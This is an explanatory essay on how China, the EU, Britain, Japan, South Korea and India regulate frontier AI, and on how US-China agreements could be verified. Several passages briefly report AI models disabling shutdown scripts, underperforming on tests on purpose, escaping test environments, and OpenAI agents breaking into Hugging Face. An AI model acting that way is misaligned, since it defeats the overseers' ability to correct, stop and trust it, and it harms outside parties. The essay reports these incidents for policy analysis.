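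The split isn't strict, since the industry ministry helped issue the rules on labelling AI-generated content, and all four bodies answer to the same Party leadership. A smaller group of researchers works on the dangers of frontier models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for instance, has a framework with "yellow lines" and "red lines". Lee believes this group has far less influence than the security and industrial bodies.

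Lee's clearest evidence is an essay Chen published in September 2026 in a magazine linked to the CAC. Chen listed six kinds of AI risk, starting with political security. He warned that hostile forces could use fake video and automated accounts to divide society, and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could cause unrest. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) adds that he named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter management of data and online information, better monitoring and more home-grown technology, but did not propose slowing development.

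The essay supports Lee's account, but a minister responsible for political security would naturally begin with that subject. The head of the planning commission might well have begun with growth.

Other Chinese leaders have shown more interest in the risk that people lose control of AI. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control", though Lee asks which humans he meant. A November article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that one specialist considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. But the article did not call for a slowdown, and China's foreign ministry has dismissed American proposals for one as fearmongering.

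### What China recommends and what it requires

China's most detailed official account of these dangers is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) by TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. TC260 wrote it with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the CAC, and released it on 14 September, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

The framework gives development and security equal weight, but in the same sentence makes innovation the first priority. It reconciles the two by giving companies room to experiment, partly in supervised "sandboxes", until they reach a safety "bottom line". Under the framework, officials should then act promptly against threats to the public's rights, national security or human survival. Its principles set no capability thresholds, so officials have to judge when a company has reached the line.

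Concern about loss of control has grown with each version. According to The Straits Times, the 2024 framework warned that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. The 2026 version also covers incidents reported by developers and researchers, in which models disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, performed badly in tests on purpose, or broke out of test environments into real systems. It warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic risks.

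TC260 also uses the word *anquan* broadly enough to include trade restrictions. Its list of AI security risks includes the possibility that certain countries will use export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software and services. TC260 therefore treats chip controls as a danger, while Americans often defend them as a way to gain time for safety.

The framework is guidance, but China also has binding rules, which deal mainly with the content AI produces for the public. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Under the national standard for these assessments, the developer keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of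 the questions it should refuse. If a company breaks the rules, regulators can order it to suspend the service.

A model could pass these tests and still be very good at breaking into computer systems. The 2023 rules also don't apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research. When controlling information conflicts with speed, Chinese regulators usually choose control. Baidu's ERNIE Bot, for example, waited about six months for approval. No comparable rule makes a company wait because its model has dangerous capabilities. Lee concludes that Chinese developers worry less about such capabilities than about politically sensitive answers that could ruin their business.

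China's approach may be changing. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. Under these, developers should become better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users are supposed to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Officials are also planning a broader AI law. If it required tests for dangerous capabilities before release, China would have a stronger rule on paper than the United States.

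### What Chinese companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a set of safety commitments. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, and the organiser was China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which belongs to a state research academy. The companies promised to have experts attack their models to find severe threats, to be open about what the models can and can't do, and to set up internal bodies responsible for safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found these commitments strongly similar to those made by companies in Seoul earlier in 2024, when Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories.

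The organisers expanded the pledge to seven commitments in July 2025, adding frontier risks and international cooperation. The pledge still lacks the most demanding promise from Seoul, not to develop or deploy a model if its risks would exceed a threshold set in advance. The Chinese signatories promise to set realistic baselines for risk but not to stop if they can't meet them, so they don't need a competitor clause like OpenAI's.

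The pledge did not lead to much public reporting. The opinion column *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 3.6% of them, about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. DeepSeek reportedly ran its own tests for frontier risks without publishing the results.

### Safety becomes a commercial matter

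Thorbecke describes a change at five leading companies in the autumn of 2026:

- Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, becoming the first major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks.
- DeepSeek paid an outside evaluator to check V4 Pro for the risk that people could lose control of it.
- Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro weaker at cyber tasks.
- Zhipu carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages.
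- Alibaba added safeguards to its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed.

Moonshot's step is the most persuasive, because the company gave up an ability that some customers would pay for. It was also responding to a recent embarrassment, since in August its earlier model, Kimi K3, had got around the test environment of Britain's AI Security Institute. Alibaba's decision is harder to interpret, because a company can also earn more from a model that nobody can download. Publishing a report demands little of a company, though hiring an outsider to write part of it exposes the company to unwelcome findings.

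Thorbecke attributes the change to the debate abroad and to growing pressure from Chinese officials. Companies also have a commercial reason to care, because a bank in Singapore or Germany choosing between a Chinese and an American model can now ask both developers for outside test results.

Customers sometimes prefer a less restricted model. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, it used Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 because the more restricted American models were less useful for the work. Chinese developers advertise open models partly for this kind of defensive research, and they might lose some of these customers if they copied all the American restrictions.

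Five companies have behaved well for only a few weeks, but even this short record matters to the argument about racing, because many Americans assume that Chinese developers will skimp on safety whatever anyone else does. If they are wrong, the two countries may be in something like an assurance game, where each side would be careful if it trusted the other to be. Outside test results are better evidence on this question than speeches about human control.

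### How the EU tried to build trust and a market together

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 under its power to create a single market. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) restates the law's stated aims, which include making the market work better, spreading the use of "human-centric and trustworthy AI", protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and supporting innovation. The European Commission writes on its *AI Act* page that the law addresses the risks of AI and "positions Europe to play a leading role globally".

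The economic argument for a common EU law is that a company can meet one standard and sell everywhere in the EU. Without such a law, a company selling software that screens job applicants might have to meet 27 different sets of national rules. A common law also lets employers buy the software without checking it from scratch, and it requires American and Chinese rivals to meet the same standard to sell in the EU. It therefore protects careful companies from being undercut by careless ones within the European market, but not when they sell abroad.

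The Act's duties depend mainly on how people use a system. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as hiring, credit and policing. Providers of chatbots and makers of deepfakes have to disclose that AI is involved. General-purpose models have separate rules, which are strictest for models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

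### How the Digital Omnibus came about

Regulation probably does not explain Europe's lag in AI, but many Europeans came to fear that the Act would make it worse. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. In September, Mario Draghi, the former European Central Bank president who wrote an influential report on European competitiveness, called for a pause in the high-risk rules. The United States also applied pressure. After Vice President Vance's criticism in February, President Trump threatened in August to put tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

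In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission linked the proposal to a wider programme to strengthen competitiveness and reduce regulatory burdens. In the final law, lawmakers gave more practical reasons: delays in producing technical standards for compliance and in setting up the national authorities that would check it, and a heavier compliance burden than they had expected.

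The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied. This table is based on the law and a summary by the law firm Cooley.

| Duty | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems used in areas such as hiring, education and policing | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
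| AI in machinery | AI Act and machinery law both applied | Mostly machinery law alone |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies had to ensure it | Companies have to take steps to support it |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse images | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
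| General-purpose and frontier models | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Unchanged |

The delay to the high-risk rules is easy to defend, because a company can't show that it meets a standard nobody has finished writing. However, the delay will affect protection for longer than 16 months. Cooley explains that a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin can stay without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. If one company launches its hiring software in November 2027 and a rival launches in January 2028, only the rival has to comply at first. Companies therefore have a reason to rush products out before the deadline.

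EU lawmakers eased some rules for businesses but kept others. The European Commission wanted to stop requiring companies to register a system in a public database when they decide for themselves that it isn't high-risk. Parliament and the member states kept the requirement and only simplified the procedure. They also kept strict limits on using sensitive personal data to look for bias.

The effect of American pressure is hard to determine. The duties on frontier models, which matter most to the largest American developers, kept their original dates. European companies that build or use high-risk systems got most of the relief, so complaints from inside Europe probably influenced the final text more than threats from Washington did.

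### What still binds frontier developers in Europe

A developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Most leading developers have signed a Code of Practice that explains how to do this, though Meta refused. Signatories must write a safety and security framework before they release a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. These frameworks resemble the voluntary ones companies publish elsewhere, but in Europe companies also use them to show they are obeying the law.

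The EU AI Act's requirements apply to a company regardless of what its rivals do. If OpenAI used its competitor clause to lower its safeguards, it would still have to satisfy the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order the developer to fix a problem, impose fines and have a model taken off the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A developer can release a model without a licence but may have to withdraw it later.

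A fine of this size could change the decision of the laboratory that would be $50 million worse off if it waited four more weeks to finish its tests. Suppose the laboratory has a turnover of $50 billion and that skipping the tests would break EU law. The maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, so a one-in-thirty chance of paying it would be enough to make the laboratory wait. For a start-up with a turnover of $100 million, the maximum is €15 million. Even a certain fine would be too small to make the start-up wait, and only the threat of losing the European market might be enough.

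The laboratory also has to believe that officials would catch it breaking the rules. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained in July that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

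The AI Office has since been fairly active. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It has also opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers to report violations, which could reveal problems that 36 evaluators would miss. Its willingness to block a model that European businesses want to use is still untested. Blocking one would be the clearest case of putting safety ahead of growth.

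The member states are further behind. By March 2026, only eight had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for AI enforcement, although the deadline was August 2025. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have settled a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

### Britain renames its institute

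The United Kingdom has no general AI law. It relies on existing regulators and on a government institute that studies frontier models. The institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and in February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. A few days earlier, the United Kingdom and the United States had declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris.

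The change narrowed the institute's focus to serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and excluded bias and freedom of speech. The institute set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office and planned to work more closely with defence scientists. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objected to the loss of work on bias. Kyle presented the new focus as part of the government's plan for economic growth, and on the same day announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

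The institute continued much of its research. It still tests new models for dangerous capabilities, studies how developers might lose control of them, and publishes much of what it finds. The United States made a similar change four months later, when it turned its own institute into CAISI.

The institute's legal position also stayed the same. It tests unreleased models by agreement with developers, and it can't stop a release, even if it thinks the model isn't ready. The Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto, but the government had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025.

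A public institute without legal powers can still influence a company. The institute didn't need Moonshot's permission to test Kimi K3, because anyone could download the weights, and the embarrassing result became international news. However, its independence is less secure than its expertise because it belongs to the same government department that tries to attract investment from the companies whose models it tests.

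### Promotion and trust in one law: Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea have each put the promotion of AI and the protection of the public into a single statute.

Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The government was worried about slow adoption. In a survey it published that year, about 27% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 69% in the United States and 81% in China. Officials hoped people would use AI more if they trusted it. The law set up a headquarters led by the prime minister and required a national plan for AI. Companies must cooperate with government measures, and officials can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and advise the companies.

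Japan's AI Promotion Act imposes no fines and relies on companies following official advice, though laws on copyright, privacy and crime still apply. This approach may work fairly well with Japanese companies, which deal with the same ministries year after year, but foreign frontier developers have less reason to follow the advice.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and has more binding duties. It promotes data centres and training data and supports small companies. It also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI and to manage the risks of "high-impact" systems in areas such as health care, hiring and lending. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and be ready to respond to accidents. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative.

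The government can fine a company up to 30 million won, or about $20,000, for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a representative or disobeying an official order. A developer that neglects its safety duties would therefore first get an order to correct the problem. The government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. In the four-week example, a $20,000 fine would make no difference even if the laboratory were certain to pay it.

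Korean start-ups still complained about the cost and uncertainty of complying. Civil society groups, by contrast, pointed out that the law mostly protects "users", who may be the hospital or employer operating a system, and does little for the patients or job applicants the system affects. A law that combines promotion with protections can disappoint both sides because the government can spend money on promotion immediately, while the protections depend on details and penalties that it can keep light.

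### India's rule for breaking ties

India is unusually open about its priorities. One of the seven principles in its November 2025 AI Governance Guidelines is "Innovation over Restraint", under which officials should prefer responsible innovation to caution, all else being equal. The guidelines recommend relying on existing laws for now and using a safety institute for research and testing.

In March 2024, India's government told platforms to get permission before offering untested AI models to the public, but it dropped the requirement within about two weeks after start-ups and investors protested. It has been firmer about deepfakes, and since February 2026 has required online platforms to label AI-generated media and remove some illegal content within three hours.

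The table compares how each of these governments treats frontier developers. The last column is a judgement based on both the governments' actions and their laws.

| | What binds a frontier developer | Who enforces it | Strongest penalty | Which aim wins a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Assessment and registration before a public launch, mainly about content | Cyberspace Administration of China | Suspension of the service | Political control over speed, but speed over caution about frontier risks |
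| European Union | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | The European Commission's AI Office | Removal from the market, or a fine of up to 3% of turnover | Safety for frontier models so far; competitiveness in the timing of the high-risk rules |
| United Kingdom | No duties specific to frontier models | Nobody; the AI Security Institute tests by agreement | None | Whichever the developer prefers |
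| Japan | A duty to cooperate with the government | The national government | Official advice, with no fine | Promotion |
| South Korea | Risk management, labelling and a local representative | Ministry of Science and ICT | A fine of about $20,000 | Promotion, because the fines are so small |
| India | No duties specific to frontier models, though platforms must label AI-generated media | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Platforms can lose legal protection for what users post | Innovation, as a stated principle |

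## Agreements between rival countries

A country's laws cannot bind developers abroad, and fear of those developers is a major reason governments are reluctant to tighten their own rules. An agreement between rivals could reduce that fear if each side could tell whether the other was keeping it. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to talk about AI risks and to set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents, but they did not agree to slow AI development.

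### When cheating pays

An agreement has to define the act it limits clearly enough that both sides would recognise a breach. Countries could keep arguing about what counts as "dangerous AI", but an inspector could at least try to measure whether a training run used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each side also needs a good chance of detecting the other's breaches early enough to respond.

Take the prisoner's dilemma from the race models, in which mutual care pays each country 3, mutual corner-cutting pays 1, and cheating a careful rival pays 4 and leaves the rival with 0. Suppose both promise to be careful, and each will go back to racing if it catches the other cheating. If d is the chance of catching a breach in time, a cheat can expect

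4(1 − d) + 1·d = 4 − 3d.

| Chance of timely detection (d) | Expected payoff from cheating | Payoff from complying |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 3 |
| 20% | 3.4 | 3 |
| 33% | 3.0 | 3 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 3 |

Complying is better than cheating once d, the chance that a breach is detected in time, exceeds one third. Detection can therefore be far from perfect, but it has to be timely. If inspectors find 60% of breaches but half of those too late, d is only 30% and cheating is the better choice. False alarms also weaken an agreement. If there is a 10% chance that a false alarm ends the agreement, the payoff from complying falls to 2.8, and d has to exceed 40% to deter cheating.

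The chance of detecting a breach also affects whether a country should sign. Without an agreement, both countries race and each gets a payoff of 1. If breaches are undetectable, a country that intends to comply should sign only if it is more than 33% confident that its partner is honest. With a 50% chance of timely detection, that threshold falls to 20%.

The time available to respond to a violation depends on how far the agreed limit is below the level that would be dangerous. Suppose a country that broke the agreement would need ten months to build something dangerous, and its rival would need four months to notice and three more to respond. The rival would then have three months to spare. But if AI tripled the speed of research, the ten months would shrink to just over three, and the violator would finish before its rival noticed.

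### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Governments have held four large AI summits since 2023. The summit texts have gained signatures, but none sets a limit that one state could detect another breaking.

| Summit | Who signed the main text | What governments promised | Who held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | To identify shared risks, support safety research and develop policies based on risk | No major participant |
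| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration; 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement | To work out shared thresholds for severe risks from frontier AI | China, which attended the ministers' meeting |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | About 60, including China and India | To make AI inclusive, open, trustworthy and sustainable | The United States and the United Kingdom |
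| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and international organisations, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom | Voluntary cooperation on access, skills, growth and trustworthy AI | No major AI power |

At Bletchley Park, governments acknowledged that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also backed a shared scientific assessment, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. The ministers in Seoul came closest to defining a specific, limited action when they said they would develop proposals for risk thresholds before the Paris summit. Companies separately promised to set thresholds. China did not sign the ministers' statement and apparently gave no public reason.

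The Paris statement contained no such thresholds. Britain and America both refused to sign it, for nearly opposite reasons. Britain complained that the statement was not clear enough about global governance and did too little on national security. America's vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry.

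At the New Delhi summit, India put development first and treated safety as one of seven themes. Companies made new promises to publish data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages, but these didn't cover when to stop. The United States signed the summit's text, though its delegation rejected global governance of AI. A government could sign without changing any existing plan, which probably explains why so many did. Such summits can still build scientific agreement and personal contacts, but governments can't learn from them whether a rival is holding back.

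### The agreement of September 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to new talks. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited the visit with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue, but the sociologist Junmin Wang, writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, saw no major breakthroughs in science and technology.

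China and the United States discussed AI again during trade consultations just before Xi's September visit to Washington, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Roytburg notes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

Each government then published its own account of the summit. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which covers AI in its seventh item. Under it, the two countries would set up an AI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and create a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese and American wording side by side. The American version is nearly identical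 but calls the technology "super intelligence" and sets the next exchange "by November". The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, but China's text keeps "AI".

Neither government's wording includes a cap on training, a shared threshold, inspections or any promise to slow down, so there was nothing to verify.

The incident channel could still be useful. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese electricity company, Chinese officials might take this for a deliberate attack, and a prompt warning could prevent retaliation. But a government that had attacked on purpose could also call it an accident, so the warning would need technical evidence that the other side could check, such as a record of what the agent did.

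Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the U.S.-China alert channel. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The United States and the Soviet Union were more precise in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon.

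### What happened in November

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026), by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, describes an ambitious agenda for the next AI talks between China and the United States, in November. Officials could agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They could also decide which incidents each side must report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one side stays silent. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that time had been too short in September for such specifics.

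On 8 October, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the US-China AI dialogue would first meet, and the ministry referred the question to another department, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development.

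Xi and Trump met on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not use that phrase and lists no agreement on AI, though in it Xi called for more coordination on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control.

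Bessent was more specific the next day. According to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, he said the leaders had agreed that a person should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military action on its own. This would extend the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but the public has only his description, and neither country could easily check the other's compliance. A commander who approves 50 targets in a minute would count as involved, even with little time to judge each one, and an outside observer can't tell from the weapon whether a person approved the strike.

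Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the promised Dialogue on 24 November as due that month. Neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting by early December. The Dialogue may have been delayed or held in private, or the governments may count the talks in Shenzhen as the Dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### What inspectors could see

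Large data centres are hard to hide. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 100,000 chips need 150 megawatts. Satellites can photograph the buildings and their power supply, but it is much harder to see what the chips are doing.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to chips, and methods that rely on people, such as protecting whistleblowers. States could combine several so that the system would still work if one failed. Baker and colleagues caution that many of these tools don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to defeat them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford, is somewhat more optimistic. It concludes that states could verify many kinds of agreement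 without speculative new technology, though they would have to prepare.

One idea is to record what a data centre's chips compute and rerun a random sample to see whether it matches what the operator declared. If 5% of the work is forbidden and inspectors check 60 random pieces, the chance that they find at least one forbidden piece is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

Sampling works well, but only for chips that inspectors know about. Suppose China declared all but 1% of the roughly one million restricted chips that SemiAnalysis's figures imply it has. The remaining 10,000 chips would need only about 15 megawatts. If each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in training, together they could complete 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days and 10²⁶ in about 290. A treaty that capped training runs at 10²⁵ operations would therefore need a nearly complete count of chips.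 A cap of 10²⁷ could be enforced with a less complete count, but would also permit much more capable models.

Nvidia has developed optional software that can help show where a chip is. An agreement would need something that owners couldn't switch off, and older chips would be hard to cover. Reinforcement learning creates another problem because a model spends much of this training producing answers, which can look like ordinary customer use. A rule that limits only the first stage of training would not cover reinforcement learning.

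Inspectors could also learn commercial or military secrets. Even when METR, an American organisation, examined Anthropic, an American company, it had to leave out evidence that Anthropic thought could help other developers. A Chinese inspector would probably get less access, and the US government would have more reason to worry about what information the inspector took back to China.

### Cooperating without slowing down

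The least demanding proposal is for rival countries to cooperate on safety without slowing AI development. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that the United States has a security interest in cooperating with China in this way, even if it doesn't trust China or share its frontier models. Both countries use the same software and supply chains, so a cyber incident caused by an AI agent could spread through other countries and reach them both.

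Rival countries can share methods for testing AI models with little verification. Researchers can try a shared method themselves, and anyone can test an open-weight model, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with Kimi K3. Governments could start sharing now, although they would have to withhold methods that would also help attackers.

Incident reports are harder to check. When OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face could report the break-in itself. If a model escaped its restrictions inside a laboratory and did no damage outside, nobody else might know. Zhang and Du acknowledge that reporting a failure burdens the company and may reveal its weaknesses, while everyone else benefits. Governments have the same incentive to keep quiet. Deadlines and standard definitions would help, but an agreement would mostly produce reports of incidents that people outside the laboratory had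 already noticed.

In Caixin, Gilad Abiri suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Each government could enforce these duties through its own laws. If both required the same tests, the tests would not put either country's developers at a disadvantage. Each government could check the other's compliance more easily for public models than for models that companies use only internally.

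### Warning signs and brakes

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, wants countries to agree in advance on when AI developers would slow or pause specified work. Developers would do this before reaching the danger, if warning signs showed that capabilities were outpacing safeguards. These signs include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models trying harder to manipulate their tests, a sudden rise in dangerous biological or cyber abilities, and unusual growth in computing.

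She thinks this is more realistic than negotiating a permanent speed limit, because the two countries need to agree only about catastrophes that neither wants. It also lets both keep competing until a warning sign appears. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and wants cheating to be detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that compliance makes strategic sense. In the example above, a one-in-three chance of timely detection was enough to meet this condition.

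Existing methods can check some of her signs much better than others. Satellite images and chip purchases would reveal a large new data centre. Measuring the share of research done by AI, or detecting a model's attempts to deceive its testers, would require evaluators inside the laboratories. Dario Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators could help domestically, but as Wagman points out, it doesn't let China or the United States see what the other's laboratories are doing in secret.

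The countries would also dispute the measurements. Suppose an American evaluator finds that AI has increased a laboratory's research speed by 90%, and the agreed threshold for slowing down is 100%. Given measurement error, the true figure could be above or below the threshold. The country that is behind has reason to argue that its rival has crossed it, and the leader has reason to deny it. An agreement would need a neutral panel to settle disputes, or a rule that doubtful results trigger a short pause while both sides gather more evidence.

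### A negotiated slowdown

The AI Futures Project's Plan A is a negotiated international slowdown that would start without requiring a warning sign first. To verify the slowdown, countries would have to know where nearly all the advanced chips are, what the large clusters are computing, and whether researchers are secretly developing methods that need fewer chips.

Present tools can do a reasonable part of the first job, little of the second and almost none of the third. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence an extinction risk, described a similar plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs, track chips and ban research that would make superintelligence easier to build. The institute thought the plan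 would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it immediately, but warned that better training methods could weaken it and that governments lacked the political will to adopt it.

A treaty that limits computing for AI becomes harder to enforce every year as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given ability halves annually, 10,000 chips will be able to do in three years what takes 80,000 today, and a small hidden site becomes a serious threat. The treaty would have to keep lowering its limit or also restrict research, which inspectors can't verify by counting chips.

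A partial slowdown would be easier to verify. Countries could first cap the growth of the largest data centres, which satellites can see, while they tested devices for monitoring chips. This would slow the most visible work before hidden work, so it would suit a country that feared a gradual race more than a sudden breakthrough.

### Doubts in Washington and Beijing

Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. At the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Many American sceptics also expect China to cheat, and think its government could hide a breach more easily than an American company, whose employees can talk to journalists. This is a strong objection to a slowdown that nobody can verify, but a weak one to an incident channel,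 which requires no restraint.

Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argue AI talks with China serve US security because they reveal China's advances, risks and weaknesses. This argument may persuade Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to send people who reveal very little.

Sceptical Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, and would tighten its controls regardless (Asia Times, 2026). They were right about the controls, since the Commerce Department restricted remote access to chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. On the same day China's foreign ministry, asked about a new supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries, objected to closed and exclusive groups in AI (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). Ng (2026),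 in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved.

A slowdown would also keep China in second place, since both countries would face equal limits on speed. Sebastian Mallaby would consider relaxing some chip restrictions in return, but that may be worth less to China than it sounds. Bessent reports few Chinese orders for the H200, despite the large orders in January. If he is right, Washington would have to offer newer chips or something else, such as a guarantee that China could use the results of shared safety research.

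### What arms control shows

Cold War history offers some support for Wagman's view that an agreement doesn't need trust. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, and let each other's inspectors watch. The treaty banned whole classes of missiles, so finding even one would be evidence of a breach. By contrast, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme after joining it.

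Although the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty provided for inspections, the United States withdrew from it in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

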